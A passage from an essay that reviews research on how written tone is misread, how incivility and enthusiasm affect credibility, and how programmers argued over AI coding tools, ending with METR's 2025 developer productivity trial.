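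Public mood is only part of the explanation, however. In the month Sharma resigned, an essay about AI by Matt Shumer, who is involved in an AI start-up, got 76.5 million views, according to SFist (2026). So alarming posts about AI already had a huge audience, and Sharma's didn't reach it. Shumer's essay described an AI doing his own work for hours without help, which may have interested people who would have ignored a resignation.

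Chance may also have played a large part. Lichtenberg describes the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, so more people repeat it. Something as minor as which accounts share a post first can start a cascade. If that happened here, an almost identical post on another day might have reached few people. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon is right.

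## Do readers hear more hostility than writers intend?

A post that spreads widely reaches people who have never met its author and can judge its tone only from the words. Writing lacks the pitch, pauses and facial expressions that help a listener judge whether "great job" is praise or an insult. The writer may not notice they are missing, because she hears the sentence in her head in the tone she means. Her readers have to guess the tone, and those who already think badly of her camp may well guess that it is unfriendly.

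### Sarcasm by email

Kruger, Epley and colleagues (2005), in *Egocentrism over e-mail*, tested how well people judge whether their tone comes across. In one experiment with 30 pairs of students, one student in each pair sent the other a mix of serious and sarcastic statements about subjects such as campus food and the weather, and predicted how often the partner would tell which was which. Senders expected their partners to be right nearly 80% of the time. Over email, the partners got little more than half right, about what they would have achieved by guessing, though they were sure they had understood. When senders spoke the statements instead, they were about equally confident, and their listeners got roughly three-quarters right, close to what the senders had predicted.

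Kruger and colleagues blame egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own point of view. In another of their experiments, people emailed jokes to a stranger and greatly overestimated how funny the stranger would find them.

Having power over others may make this worse. The Association for Psychological Science's *You're Joking* describes an experiment by Adam Galinsky's team in which 42 students imagined having a terrible meal at a restaurant recommended by a colleague's friend, and then the friend receiving an email that called the restaurant "marvelous, just marvelous". Students who had first written about a time when they had power over someone were more likely to assume the friend would notice the sarcasm. A famous researcher who jokes to 100,000 followers might make the same assumption, although the experiment was small and no real friend read the email.

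Later experiments found the same overconfidence, but readers did better than in the sarcasm test. Holtgraves (2022), in *Implicit communication of emotions via written text messages*, asked people to convey 22 emotions by text message without naming them. Readers who named the emotion in their own words were right 20% of the time, under strict scoring that counted "mad" as wrong for "angry". Readers who chose from a list were right almost half the time. Most wrong answers were still correctly positive or negative (85% in the first experiment and 91% in the second), so a reader might mistake frustration for anger but seldom for joy. When readers confused positive and negative emotions, they more often took a negative message for a positive one than the reverse, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they heard too much hostility.

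The senders in Holtgraves's experiments could not tell which of their messages readers had understood. In the first experiment, their confidence on an 11-point scale averaged 5.75 for messages that readers understood and 5.80 for messages that readers misunderstood.

Readers also have trouble judging how strong a writer's feelings are. In research described by the Association for Psychological Science, Monica Riordan and Lauren Trichtinger had people write emotional emails to friends and strangers. Readers could tell that a writer was angry, but not how angry. Friends were especially confident in their judgments but still did badly. In an argument about AI, a reader could similarly mistake mild annoyance at a claim for contempt towards the person who made it.

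### Messages between people who know each other

The best evidence against widespread misreading comes from real messages. In *I get u*, Pollmann and Roos (2025) asked people to find a text from a friend, or an email from someone at work or university, and rate how positive it had seemed when it arrived. The sender then rated how positive it was meant to be. On a scale from 1 to 9, the senders of 171 texts averaged 7.4 and the receivers 7.3. For 61 emails, senders averaged 6.9 and receivers 7.1. These results rule out an average difference of more than half a point in either direction.

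But averages can match even if many people misread individual messages, as long as some read them too harshly and others too kindly. The correlation between senders' and receivers' ratings was only 0.33 for texts and 0.38 for emails. Nearly all the messages were friendly, and the correlation might have been higher if they had varied more.

Pollmann and Roos probably also missed unpleasant messages, because each receiver had to invite the sender to take part, which is awkward if the sender has just been rude. Receivers rated all 361 emails in the study 6.6 on average, but rated the 61 whose senders took part 7.1. The study is good evidence that friendly everyday messages don't usually sound hostile. Pollmann and Roos suggest that people may be more likely to misread messages about serious or negative subjects.

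A message can also hurt someone who has understood every word. Pollmann and Roos discuss an earlier study of work emails that had upset their recipients. One email told all staff to work at least two Sundays a month, which looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that the recipient went to church on Sundays. Recipients rated their emails as more negative than outside observers did (5.1 versus 4.5 on a seven-point scale).

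### How angry were the authors?

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, studied strangers arguing about politics, which is closer to the AI debate. In 2020 they used software to find new tweets about divisive subjects, such as a Supreme Court nomination. Within 15 minutes of each tweet, they messaged the writer to ask how outraged he or she had felt while writing it, on a scale from 1 to 7. In two rounds, 333 writers replied. The researchers then showed the tweets, without names, to Democrats and Republicans who used social media, and asked them to guess how each writer had felt.

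The readers' guesses were about 0.6 points too high in both rounds, and again when 350 new readers judged the second set of tweets. The guesses rose and fell with the authors' own ratings, so readers were detecting a real emotion but overestimating its strength. They didn't overestimate how happy the authors were, which suggests that they weren't exaggerating every emotion.

Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that a data-processing error had duplicated some observations in these three studies. The results held up after he corrected the error. His check used the original data, so it confirms the calculations but doesn't show that other authors and readers would produce the same gap.

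The gap may arise because readers hear anger that isn't in the text, or because writers express more anger than they feel, since outrage wins approval from their own side. Brady and colleagues could not fully separate these explanations, but two results favour the first. People who spent more time following politics on social media overestimated outrage more, although the correlation was weak (about 0.2), and writers' history of likes and shares did not predict the gap. Perhaps people who see a lot of outrage online learn to expect it. Some writers may also have calmed down by the time they answered, or may not have wanted to admit how angry they had been.

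Readers on X usually know more than these readers did, including who wrote a post, which camp the author belongs to and what the author said last week. This context could correct a misreading, but it could also make a neutral post from a disliked person seem contemptuous.

### How a whole camp comes to look furious

An error of 0.6 on a seven-point scale is small, but it can grow when people judge a group from many posts at once. Brady and colleagues made two imitation Twitter feeds from the tweets they had collected. The writers of the tweets in both feeds had reported the same average outrage, but readers had greatly overestimated the outrage in the first feed's tweets and judged the second feed's more accurately. People who saw the first feed put the group's outrage at 5.8, compared with 3.5 among those who saw the second.

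Most of that difference came from the choice of tweets. Earlier readers had judged the tweets in the first feed one at a time and given them an average of 5.3. People who saw the same tweets together rated the group half a point higher. Brady and colleagues think they gave extra weight to the angriest ones.

In a further experiment, about 1,000 people saw one of the two feeds and guessed how its members felt about the opposing party. The two groups of authors had reported being equally angry. But on a thermometer-style scale where lower numbers mean colder feelings, people who saw the first feed guessed 16 and those who saw the second guessed 48. People who saw the first feed also thought it more acceptable to post something outraged there.

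The people who post most can further distort readers' impression of a camp. Brady and colleagues cite research showing that a small number of politically extreme users write most of the political posts that people see, partly because of how platforms rank posts. In an invented example, 100 people in a camp post about AI. Ninety of them are fairly calm, at 2 on the outrage scale, and post once a week. The other ten are at 6 and post 20 times a week. The average member is at 2.4, but the average post is at 4.8 because the angry ten write 200 of the 290 posts. If readers then add 0.6 to each post, the camp seems to be at 5.4. Four-fifths of that 3-point error comes from the difference in how often people post, and would remain even if everybody read tone perfectly.

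Overestimating a camp's anger may also change how its members behave. Brady and colleagues suggest that people who think their own side is furious might act angrier than they are to fit in, while moderates might keep quiet because they believe they are outnumbered. Either reaction would make the feed even angrier. Their experiments measured what people believed about a group, not what they later posted, so the effect on behavior is a guess.

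### Criticism as part of the job

Software engineers criticise each other's work in writing every day. In code review, a programmer submits a change to a program, and at least one colleague examines it, asks for improvements and decides whether to accept it. The reviewer often has to say that the work isn't good enough, and the programmer often disagrees.

Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Developers' Negative Feelings about Code Review*, studied code review at Google, where it is mandatory. They interviewed 14 developers, surveyed 1,317, and compared the answers with records of the reviews. They looked for "pushback", which they defined as the perception of unnecessary personal conflict while a reviewer is holding up a change. Because the definition depends on perception, a harmless comment that the developer takes as an attack would count.

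Pushback was relatively rare, and all 14 interviewees found code review helpful. But an aggressive comment could have lasting effects. Developers described shock, frustration, shame and doubts about their ability. Some never sent code to that reviewer again or avoided projects that might involve the same person. Others asked teammates to check their work before they submitted it. These effects came up in only a few interviews, so it's unclear how common they are.

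Egelman and colleagues also tried to detect pushback from the records alone. They flagged a review if it was in the top tenth on any of three measures: the reviewers' time (48 minutes), the author's time after asking for the review (112 minutes), or the number of batches of comments (nine). This caught most of the reviews in which developers felt pushback, but also many in which nobody did. Some reviews take a long time because the code is difficult or an experienced engineer is teaching a new one. Long arguments about AI may likewise be less hostile than they look to someone who only counts the replies.

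Murphy-Hill and Cheng (2022), in *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review*, found that the amount of pushback developers got at Google varied with their gender, race or ethnicity, and age. They estimate that the extra pushback takes more than 1,000 hours of engineers' time a day, and they link the differences to reviewers' biases, conscious or not. If that is correct, many of the developers who get more pushback are right to think a reviewer is being harder on them.

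### The Linux mailing list

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, have a reputation for harsher reviews. Programmers email their changes, called patches, to a public list, where senior developers called maintainers accept or reject them. Ferreira, Cheng and Adams (2021), in *The "Shut the f**k up" Phenomenon*, analysed 1,545 emails about rejected patches. They looked for seven uncivil features: bitter frustration, impatience, irony, mockery, name-calling, threats and vulgarity.

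Most of the emails were purely technical. Two-thirds of the rest had at least one uncivil feature, which is less than a third of all the emails. The most common features were frustration, name-calling and impatience. Only name-calling is clearly an insult, and a stricter definition of incivility would have produced a lower figure. Ferreira and colleagues chose emails about rejected patches because they expected conflict there, so emails about accepted patches would probably be more polite.

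The study found no evidence that incivility was linked to particular people or topics, or to whether there was an argument. People also had the same kinds of disagreement politely, so a maintainer can reject bad code without insulting its author. Maintainers often became uncivil when a developer broke the community's conventions or proposed an unsuitable solution, while developers often became uncivil because of the feedback they received.

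After an uncivil email, the person it was aimed at most often stopped taking part in the discussion. Some replied politely, and a few were uncivil in return. Some of those who stopped may have done so for reasons that had little to do with the insult, because a programmer whose patch has been rejected has less reason to keep talking. But Egelman and colleagues quote a kernel developer who left over the list's style of communication and wrote that, given the choice, "I would never send another patch".

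Before analysing the emails, Ferreira and colleagues held a session at a Linux conference, where 22 people filled in a survey. Eighteen of them had experienced incivility. The researchers asked them to classify three emails from the list. Half thought the first one was civil, 30% thought it was uncivil, and the others couldn't decide.

The man who had received that email happened to be in the room, and he explained that it came from a co-worker of 20 years who was not a native English speaker. But a newcomer on the same thread had not understood the message clearly. Most arguments about AI on X have readers like that newcomer, who can see what two old rivals write to each other but don't know how the two get on.

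Software did no better with these emails. Two programs for detecting emotion in text both labelled the first email negative but disagreed about the other two. Such programs often misclassify engineers' writing because of technical terms like "killing" a process, which only means stopping it. Researchers who use software to measure hostility among programmers may therefore count hostility that no programmer would notice.

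### Insults that are meant

Misreading can't explain everything that sounds hostile. One email in Ferreira and colleagues' study told a developer in capital letters to shut up, swore at him and called a patch "obviously crap". The sender's frustration may have been understandable, since a typical maintainer gets hundreds of emails a day, but a reader who found the email insulting had not misread it. The same is true of the posts that spread after Coxon's resignation and called effective altruism a "doomer cult".

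Readers can also miss hostility in text. In the sarcasm experiment, they could err by taking a sarcastic remark seriously or by hearing sarcasm that wasn't there. Readers presumably mistake some sneers at the other camp for compliments.

Writers don't always report their own intentions accurately. Someone who has mocked an opponent and drawn complaints may say it was only a joke, and may even believe it. Studies that compare readers' impressions with writers' own accounts treat the writer as correct, so they will overstate how much readers misread if writers play down their contempt.

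Asking the writer is still the easiest way to find out what a remark meant. At the Linux session, 14 of the 22 people said they would talk privately to someone who had been uncivil to them. Colleagues can talk privately more easily than strangers on X, who usually have to ask in public.

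## Does a harsh tone cost the speaker credibility, and does it ever pay?

People who read and understand an insult may think less of its author or of its target. They may believe the argument less, or believe it just as much but dislike the person who made it. Psychologists have tried to separate these reactions by showing people the same argument in different tones.

### Scientists who insult each other

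König and Jucks (2019), in *Hot topics in science communication*, had people watch a scientific debate online. In some versions a speaker complained of "a series of methodological mistakes", and in others he called the mistakes "really dumb". The researchers also introduced him to some viewers as a scientist and to others as a lobbyist, making four versions in all.

When the speaker was aggressive, viewers trusted him less, found his information less credible and felt they had learned less from the debate. They also trusted him less if they thought he was a lobbyist, but his job made no difference to how credible they found his information. So rude language damaged his argument as well as his reputation, while a suspect employer damaged only his reputation. (In the foot-powder experiment, learning of a specific conflict of interest did make people doubt the claim, so the effect of an employer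 may depend on how directly its money bears on the question.)

Tkotz, Kienhues and colleagues, in *Keep Calm in Heated Debates* (2021), tested what happens when both sides are rude. They gave 222 student teachers in Germany a newspaper article about two education researchers who disagreed over PAVLOV, an invented computer program for learning vocabulary. The article had two versions with the same arguments, but where one had a researcher "reply", the other had him "retort aggressively". Readers then rated the two researchers together on scales from 1 to 7.

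| Rating | Neutral article | Hostile article |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 5.06 | 4.79 |
| Integrity | 4.76 | 4.05 |
| Benevolence | 4.77 | 4.05 |

Readers thought the rude researchers knew their subject almost as well as the polite ones, but were less honest and less concerned about other people. Readers were also more likely to think the rude researchers had a personal conflict (4.2 against 2.5 on a seven-point scale). They still noticed the real disagreement, since both groups of readers were about equally likely to say that the researchers relied on different findings.

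The two groups gave nearly the same answer when asked whether a school should use PAVLOV, 63 and 62 on a scale up to 100. But the experiment wasn't a good test of whether tone affects people's opinions, because one researcher was for the program, the other was against it, and both were rude. If readers discounted both arguments equally, the effects would have cancelled out. More reassuringly, readers of the hostile article blamed the researchers but thought educational research was just as useful to teachers as the other group did.

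In *How to Communicate Science to the Public?*, König (a different König), Altenmueller and colleagues (2025) reviewed 171 publications on science writing. They recommend a neutral tone, because readers of aggressive language tend to think less of the scientist and of the quality of the argument. But they found no sign that tone changes how worried readers are about a risk, what they intend to do about it or which policies they support. They also warn that many effects vary between studies, and that many of the studies were probably too small to detect effects of the usual size.

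### Jokes that work and jokes that don't

Much of the hostility in the AI debate is snark, and people who use it may hope the humor makes it less offensive. Yeo, Freiling and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Use of Aggressive Satirical Humor on Perceptions of Trustworthiness*, tested this with 723 people, who heard a recording of a scientist talking about renewable energy with gentle satire, harsh satire or neither. People who heard satire thought the scientist was more aggressive, and those who perceived more aggression trusted the scientist less. The link between perceived aggression and trust is only a correlation, so some listeners may have heard aggression because they disliked the scientist from the start.

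In *Wit meets wisdom* (2025), Frank, Cacciatore and colleagues showed participants a post on X in which a scientist shared a cartoon about AI. The cartoon made fun of AI's effects on society, gave AI human characteristics, or did both, and a control group saw no joke. The combined version amused people most, and people who were more amused liked the scientist more. But after the researchers accounted for amusement, the joke's remaining effect on the scientist's image was negative. A joke that nobody finds funny therefore probably makes a scientist look worse than no joke at all.

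Frank and colleagues used only gentle satire because they worried that anything harsher would backfire. Their cartoons also mocked a technology, whereas a joke about "doomers" or "boosters" mocks people. People in the mocked camp are less likely to find such a joke funny, so it could make its author more popular with one half of the audience and less popular with the other.

### Enthusiasm can cost trust too

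Readers also distrust people who are too positive. In *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information* (König and Jucks, 2019), 270 German students read a forum post about using AI to interpret brain scans. The post described an experiment in which an algorithm used people's brain activity to work out what they were looking at, such as a bird or an aeroplane. The enthusiastic version also included remarks such as "I think this result is simply groundbreaking!"

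Students who read the enthusiastic post thought its author was more manipulative and less knowledgeable, and found the information less credible, although the researchers had expected enthusiasm to help. Enthusiasm also lowered ratings of the author's integrity and benevolence when he was a scientist, but did not change them when he was a lobbyist. Perhaps readers expect a scientist to be more restrained than a lobbyist.

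A second experiment, *Effects of Positive Language and Profession on Trustworthiness and Credibility* (König and Jucks, 2020), had 242 students read a post in favour of a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. One version praised the study behind the claim eight times in a few sentences, with words such as "magnificent" and "exemplary". The praise lowered the message's credibility from 3.75 to 3.24 on a seven-point scale and raised the author's score for manipulativeness from 4.18 to 4.93. This time it made no difference whether the author was a scientist or a lobbyist.

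But the praise didn't make students less likely to agree that the drug worked. Their average agreement was 3.80 after the neutral post and 3.95 after the gushing one, a difference that could easily be chance. This post argued for only one side, so the effects of tone couldn't cancel out as they might have in the PAVLOV experiment. That makes the result better evidence that people can lose trust in a writer without changing their opinion of what he says.

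These results suggest that an engineer who calls every new model groundbreaking may lose readers' trust in the same way as a critic who calls every new model garbage. That is a guess, though, because the experiments used much heavier praise than most engineers do, and one of them concerned a drug. Speech may also differ from writing. König and Jucks mention an earlier study in which people who heard an enthusiastic version of a podcast trusted its host more than those who heard a neutral version did.

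### Do rude arguments change fewer minds?

In *Uncivil yet persuasive?*, Vargiu, Nai and Valli (2024) measured persuasion directly. They asked 1,340 people in Switzerland and 1,820 in the United States for their opinion on a political issue before and after showing them an argument from an online discussion. The Swiss issues included whether schools should use pornography in sex education. The rude version of the argument began with remarks like "this is insane!!!", and the civil version with remarks like "I understand that people might have different views, but I cannot agree".

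The researchers predicted that rudeness would make the argument less persuasive, but they didn't find that it generally did. Rude arguments worked better on people with "darker" personality traits, such as a willingness to manipulate others. In the American study, they also worked better on people with populist attitudes, who see politics as a struggle between ordinary people and a corrupt elite. These experiments tested people who were paying attention. The researchers excluded almost half of the Swiss respondents for failing an attention check. Tone might have more influence on people who skim posts on X, because they take in less of the argument.

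Rude comments from bystanders can also affect how people read an article. In *The "Nasty Effect"* (2014), Anderson, Brossard and colleagues showed a representative sample of Americans a blog post about nanotechnology, followed by either civil or rude comments. According to Scientific American's *More on rudeness civility and the care and feeding of online conversations*, 43% of people who saw civil comments thought the risks were low and 46% thought they were high. Among people who saw rude comments, 32% thought the risks were low and 52% thought they were high.

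Brossard described this as polarisation, and the paper's evidence is that rude comments widened the gap in perceived risk between more and less religious people, and between people who supported nanotechnology and people who didn't. The percentages alone don't show polarisation. If people had moved towards both extremes, more would have thought the risk was low and more would have thought it was high. Instead, fewer thought it was low, more thought it was high, and the share who gave neither answer rose from about 11% to 16%.

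Later experiments found that rude comments can make a news article seem more biased, and that people who read toxic comments write more toxic comments themselves. In a German experiment with 301 people, angry comments under an expert's post reduced trust in the expert mainly when the post relied on personal anecdotes rather than scientific research.

### What helps in real arguments

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, a user posts an opinion, explains the reasons for it and invites others to argue against it. If a reply changes the user's view, the user awards it a "delta". In 2016 Chenhao Tan and colleagues compared pairs of similar replies to the same post, only one of which had received a delta. The replies that received deltas tended to be longer and to use different words from the original post, which suggests that they introduced new considerations. They also contained more hedges, such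 as "it could be the case that". Some back-and-forth helped, but a delta was very unlikely after about five rounds of replies between a challenger and the original poster.

The winning replies were longer, which left more room for hedges, and they may have contained better arguments. The forum also provides little evidence about insults, because its moderators remove rude comments. The people who post there have asked to be challenged, unlike most people arguing about AI on X.

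In 2020, Michael Yeomans, Julia Minson and colleagues studied a more general skill they called "conversational receptiveness", which means using language that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view. They had people reply to opinions they disagreed with, asked others to rate how receptive the replies were, and trained software to recognise the features that receptive replies shared. Receptive writers acknowledged the other person's view ("I understand that..."), pointed out where they agreed, and hedged their claims. Less receptive writers used more flat denials and more words such as "because" and "therefore", which can make a reply sound like a lecture.

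For example, suppose someone says that recent safety tests have raised her p(doom). An unreceptive reply would be "No, those tests don't mean anything, because the researchers told the model what to do." A more receptive one would be "I agree that some of those results are hard to explain. I think they might depend on how the researchers set up the test." Both replies make the same objection, but the second gives her less reason to defend herself before she considers it.

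Yeomans and colleagues found that government executives preferred receptive discussion partners as teammates and advisers. The executives' ratings of their own receptiveness didn't match their partners' ratings of them. On Wikipedia, editors who began a disagreement receptively later received fewer personal attacks. The researchers also taught people to write receptively in a short lesson. Readers from the other side then found those people's messages more persuasive and were more willing to work with them.

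However, people can find a message persuasive without changing their minds. The civil arguments in Vargiu and colleagues' experiments began with the kind of phrases that Yeomans and colleagues recommend, but they didn't reliably change more opinions than the rude ones. The main benefit of receptive language may be that the other person keeps talking. This matters a lot if mistrust divides people as it does in O'Connor and Weatherall's simulations, where groups split permanently only when some members stop listening to others altogether.

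### The case for being harsh

One argument for harshness is that it attracts attention. In May 2019 Bill Nye, an American science presenter, swore at the audience of a television comedy show and called them idiots for doing so little about climate change. SciCommBites' *Do climate change communications need more f***ing aggression?* attributes outbursts like his to frustration, which any scientist who has repeated the same warning for decades might share. Vargiu and colleagues also cite research showing that rude politicians can draw attention and mobilise supporters.

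Whether the attention is worth it depends on how many people the speaker drives away. Suppose a calm post reaches 1,000 people and persuades 4% of them, while a harsh one reaches 10,000 and persuades 2%. The harsh post persuades 200 people and the calm one 40. But if the harsh post also turns 3% of its readers against the author's cause, it loses 300 people and does more harm than good. The author is unlikely to notice, because people who agree will like and share the post, while most who don't will scroll past.

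Harshness can also show that a matter is urgent. In spring 2020, Chu, Yuan and Liu gave 464 American students a letter from a doctor about COVID-19 (*Call them COVIDiots*, 2021). Some read an aggressive version that blamed other people's "stupidity and selfishness" for prolonging the pandemic, while others read a neutral version that gave the same advice without insults. Students who read the aggressive letter thought it was less appropriate for a doctor, but they were slightly more supportive of measures such as stay-at-home orders and slightly more willing to follow the doctor's advice.

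The difference in support was 0.20 points on a five-point scale, excluding the harm done by breaking readers' expectations of how a doctor should write. Including that harm gives a total difference of about 0.14. The students were also a receptive audience, with average support of 4.28 out of 5. The doctor was insulting people who ignored the rules, and the experiment can't show how those people would have reacted.

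Chu and colleagues think that readers who see a doctor as similar to themselves take the doctor's anger as a sign that the situation is serious, while other readers attribute it to the doctor's personality. Their results partly fit this explanation. Among students who felt similar to the doctor, those who found the letter more inappropriate also thought COVID-19 was more dangerous, while among students who felt different, those who found it more inappropriate mainly liked the doctor less. But the difference in perceived danger between the two groups wasn't statistically significant. If the explanation is right, an angry post about AI risk could alarm the author's own camp and only annoy everyone else.

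The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is also meant to convey urgency. It is alarming, but it isn't uncivil in the sense used here because it doesn't insult or mock anyone, though some people consider it harsh rhetoric. The experiments on insults therefore provide little evidence about whether the title makes Yudkowsky and Soares less credible.

*Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings* (Agley, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) is a closer comparison. It tested whether people trust scientists less when they go beyond reporting results and say what everyone should do. The researchers showed 1,526 Americans a social media post about a study of face masks. Half saw a version that included the study's recommendation that everyone start wearing masks immediately. The recommendation had no measurable effect on trust overall, though there was weak evidence that it made liberals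 trust the post's author more and conservatives less.

So scientists can probably make strong recommendations without losing much trust. But the book's title also expresses near-certainty, which the mask experiment didn't test. Someone who puts p(doom) at 10% may find the title absurd and never read the arguments. But Yudkowsky and Soares mean what the title says, so a milder one would have misrepresented their view.

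### Tone policing

Another argument for harshness is that polite critics are easy to ignore, especially when they criticise someone with more status. Psychologists quarrelled over this in 2016, after Susan Fiske, a former president of the Association for Psychological Science, drafted a column that accused some critics of "methodological terrorism". She objected to people who bypassed peer review and used blogs and social media to attack researchers' work, and sometimes their characters. At the time, critics were challenging several famous findings, including the claim that standing in a "power pose" changes a person's hormone levels.

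The draft spread online, but the published version did not include its most notorious phrase. Andrew Gelman, a statistician and one of the best-known critics, replied on his blog that psychology had ignored serious errors for years. He thought critics were using blogs because journals had been reluctant to publish corrections.

Some of Fiske's opponents called her complaint tone policing, which means responding to the tone of a criticism instead of its substance. If a critic shows that a result comes from a statistical error and the author replies only that the critic is rude, the error is still there. People with high status have more to gain from this tactic, because people listen to them even when they speak mildly. Vargiu and colleagues discuss a political version, "civility policing", in which an establishment uses rules of politeness to dismiss minority views. They suggest this can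 make people who already feel ignored more receptive to rude politicians.

A researcher who studies the harm done by hiring software might have the same experience. If she complains angrily that a company has ignored her findings for years, and its executives say they would be happy to talk once she calms down, they have put off answering her. Their earlier refusals may even have caused her anger.

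But people can object to an insult without avoiding the argument. If an author corrects the statistical error and also asks the critic to stop calling her a fraud, it would be unfair to accuse her of tone policing, since she has already dealt with the criticism. A critic who has made a personal attack can even use that accusation to avoid a legitimate complaint, by dismissing anyone who objects. Insults also harm people other than their target. A junior researcher who sees a colleague mocked may decide not to publish her data, or not to admit a mistake.

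It is also hard to tell how much the harshness achieved. Some of the most damaging evidence against power posing came from a larger experiment that failed to find the effect on hormones. The study appeared in 2015 in an ordinary psychology journal and was written in ordinary academic language. Perhaps psychologists paid more attention to it because bloggers were criticizing power posing so loudly, or perhaps they would have accepted it anyway.

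### Does one's own side enjoy it?

A harsh writer who loses the other camp's trust may not become more popular in her own. Research on social media finds that users get more likes and shares when they express outrage, but sharing a post is different from approving of the person who wrote it. In 2018 Jeremy Frimer and Linda Skitka found that rude remarks by politicians, including Donald Trump, lowered their approval even among supporters. Vargiu and colleagues report that most studies agree. People generally penalise rudeness from their own party as much as from the other one, and one study found that they penalise their own party's rudeness more.

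Both findings could be true if a small number of supporters do most of the sharing. Suppose a writer has 1,000 followers, and 50 of them love her attacks on the other camp and share every one. Another 400 find the attacks embarrassing but say nothing. She would see many shares and no complaints, and might conclude that her followers wanted more.

Experiments on science communication give mixed results. In *It's Global Warming, Stupid* (Yuan and Lu, 2020), 423 people read messages about climate change in different tones. The more aggressive messages were more likely to produce "reactance", the resistance people feel when someone tries to push them into something. Liberals reacted more negatively than conservatives, although American liberals are more likely to be worried about climate change. But Chu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on genetically modified food in which supporters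 of the technology preferred an aggressive communicator to a polite one. Yuan, Besley and Lou (2018), in *Does being a jerk work?*, found that readers of science blogs liked aggressive scientists less but may have thought their messages were better.

Harshness may also worsen relations between groups. In *Polarized Populists*, 1,081 Americans read a campaign message from an invented candidate and then rated Democrats and Republicans. Messages that combined character attacks with incivility and populist language increased affective polarisation compared with positive messages. Some of that difference could have come from the positive messages making people feel warmer towards the other party.

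A movement may benefit from its harshest members even if they damage their reputations. Sociologists call this a "radical flank effect". In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested it in experiments about the animal rights and climate movements. When one group in a movement used extreme tactics, people became more supportive of a moderate group in the same movement, because it seemed more reasonable by comparison. Extreme demands did not have this effect.

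By the same logic, Yudkowsky could make Bengio's warnings sound moderate. But the result may not apply, because it concerns extreme tactics, and Yudkowsky is known for an extreme prediction and extreme demands. The effect also requires an audience that can tell the two groups apart. Someone who sees everyone worried about extinction as a "doomer" may hold Yudkowsky's statements against Bengio.

### When the readers are experts

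Nearly all of these experiments tested members of the public or students. König, Altenmueller and colleagues reviewed 246 relevant studies, very few of which involved professionals such as doctors or teachers. Most participants couldn't check the claims, so tone was one of the few clues they had.

A machine-learning researcher who reads that a paper contains "really dumb" mistakes can check whether it does. If the mistakes are real, she may forgive the critic's tone or even admire it, but if they aren't, the critic will look worse than a polite critic who made the same objection. Harshness could therefore make an expert's reputation depend more on being right. Experiments on lay readers can't test this.

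Experts can't always check a claim, however, especially one about extinction. They also choose whose work to read. If they avoid harsh critics, as some developers at Google did, or leave the discussion, as many did on the Linux mailing list, a critic who is right about the mistakes could still fail to reach the people who need to correct them.

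## What does the programmers' dispute over AI coding tools show?

Programmers have quarrelled about AI coding tools even though they can try them on their own work and shouldn't need to judge them by the tone of the people who recommend them. In June 2025 the programmer Thomas Ptacek published *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts* on the blog of Fly.io, the hosting company where he works, and called it "a heartfelt provocation". Willison (2025) reported 695 comments within two hours on Hacker News, a site where programmers vote on links and discuss them. The essay eventually received 2,356 points (roughly, votes) there, according to Plushcap's *Content Deep Dive*.

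Willison thought Ptacek's frustrated tone captured how it feels to be an experienced programmer who keeps telling people online that language models are useful. Much of the discussion was less sympathetic. A copy of the thread on frontpage begins with one person claiming to have gone from a "3-4x programmer" to a "9-15x programmer" and another joking about having reached 500x. Another commenter complained that there was no middle ground between people who called the tools useless and people who compared them to fire.

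Ptacek later said that he had wanted to disrupt a "static, unproductive equilibrium of uninformed arguments", not necessarily to persuade the sceptics. He thought the comments had proved him right, though he could have said the same about almost any angry reaction.

### Two rude essays

Ludicity, a blogger with a software consultancy, ignored the essay until it began to circulate in communities he respected. Then he wrote *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI*.

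Both men were rude. Ptacek wrote that talented people were, "out of spite", doing work AI could do better, and he told programmers who worried about copied code to shove their concern up their ass. Ludicity called Ptacek's ethics "trash-tier" and addressed him by increasingly silly names, ending with "Tommy Gun". But Ptacek also described his sceptical friends as smarter than he was, and Ludicity found Ptacek funny and a good writer.

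They disagreed less about the facts than the titles suggest. Both found the tools useful for tedious work and thought executives were wrong to force AI on their staff. Ptacek's main point was that sceptics had tried the wrong thing, pasting code out of a chatbot, while serious users had moved on to agents. These are programs in which a language model edits files, runs the code, reads the error messages and tries again. The table shows his main claims and Ludicity's answers.

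| Ptacek's claim | Ludicity's answer |
|---|---|
| Agents are so new that failures from six months ago don't count | Enthusiasts sounded just as sure six months ago, so someone should demonstrate the gains |
| AI can write much of the tedious code that fills most projects | It probably helps with many tedious problems, but the live demonstrations he watched didn't look much faster |
| Invented functions hardly matter, because agents test their code and fix the errors | No direct answer, though he quotes someone whose agent spent five hours failing to fix test errors |
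| Mediocre code is often good enough | No answer |
| A friend says colleagues who avoid AI seem to be "standing still" | The friend may be wrong about his own speed |
| Programmers have no respect for copyright, so they can't complain about copied code | Some programmers' piracy doesn't excuse large companies |
| AI gets about the right amount of attention | It gets far too much, and managers say they can't fund projects without pretending to use it |

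The copyright dispute is about right and wrong, so no experiment could settle it, but an experiment could bear on the dispute about Ptacek's friend. Ptacek vouched for his friend as someone with no reason to lie, and Ludicity replied that people can be honestly mistaken about how productive they are. About a month later, researchers published a test of whether people misjudge their own productivity.

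### The 2025 trial

METR, the organisation that evaluates AI models, ran the test between February and June 2025 and published the results in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one. The 246 tasks took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, the programmers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude models.

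Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The programmers misjudged what effect AI would have, though they could predict fairly well which tasks would take long. Their predicted times for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6.

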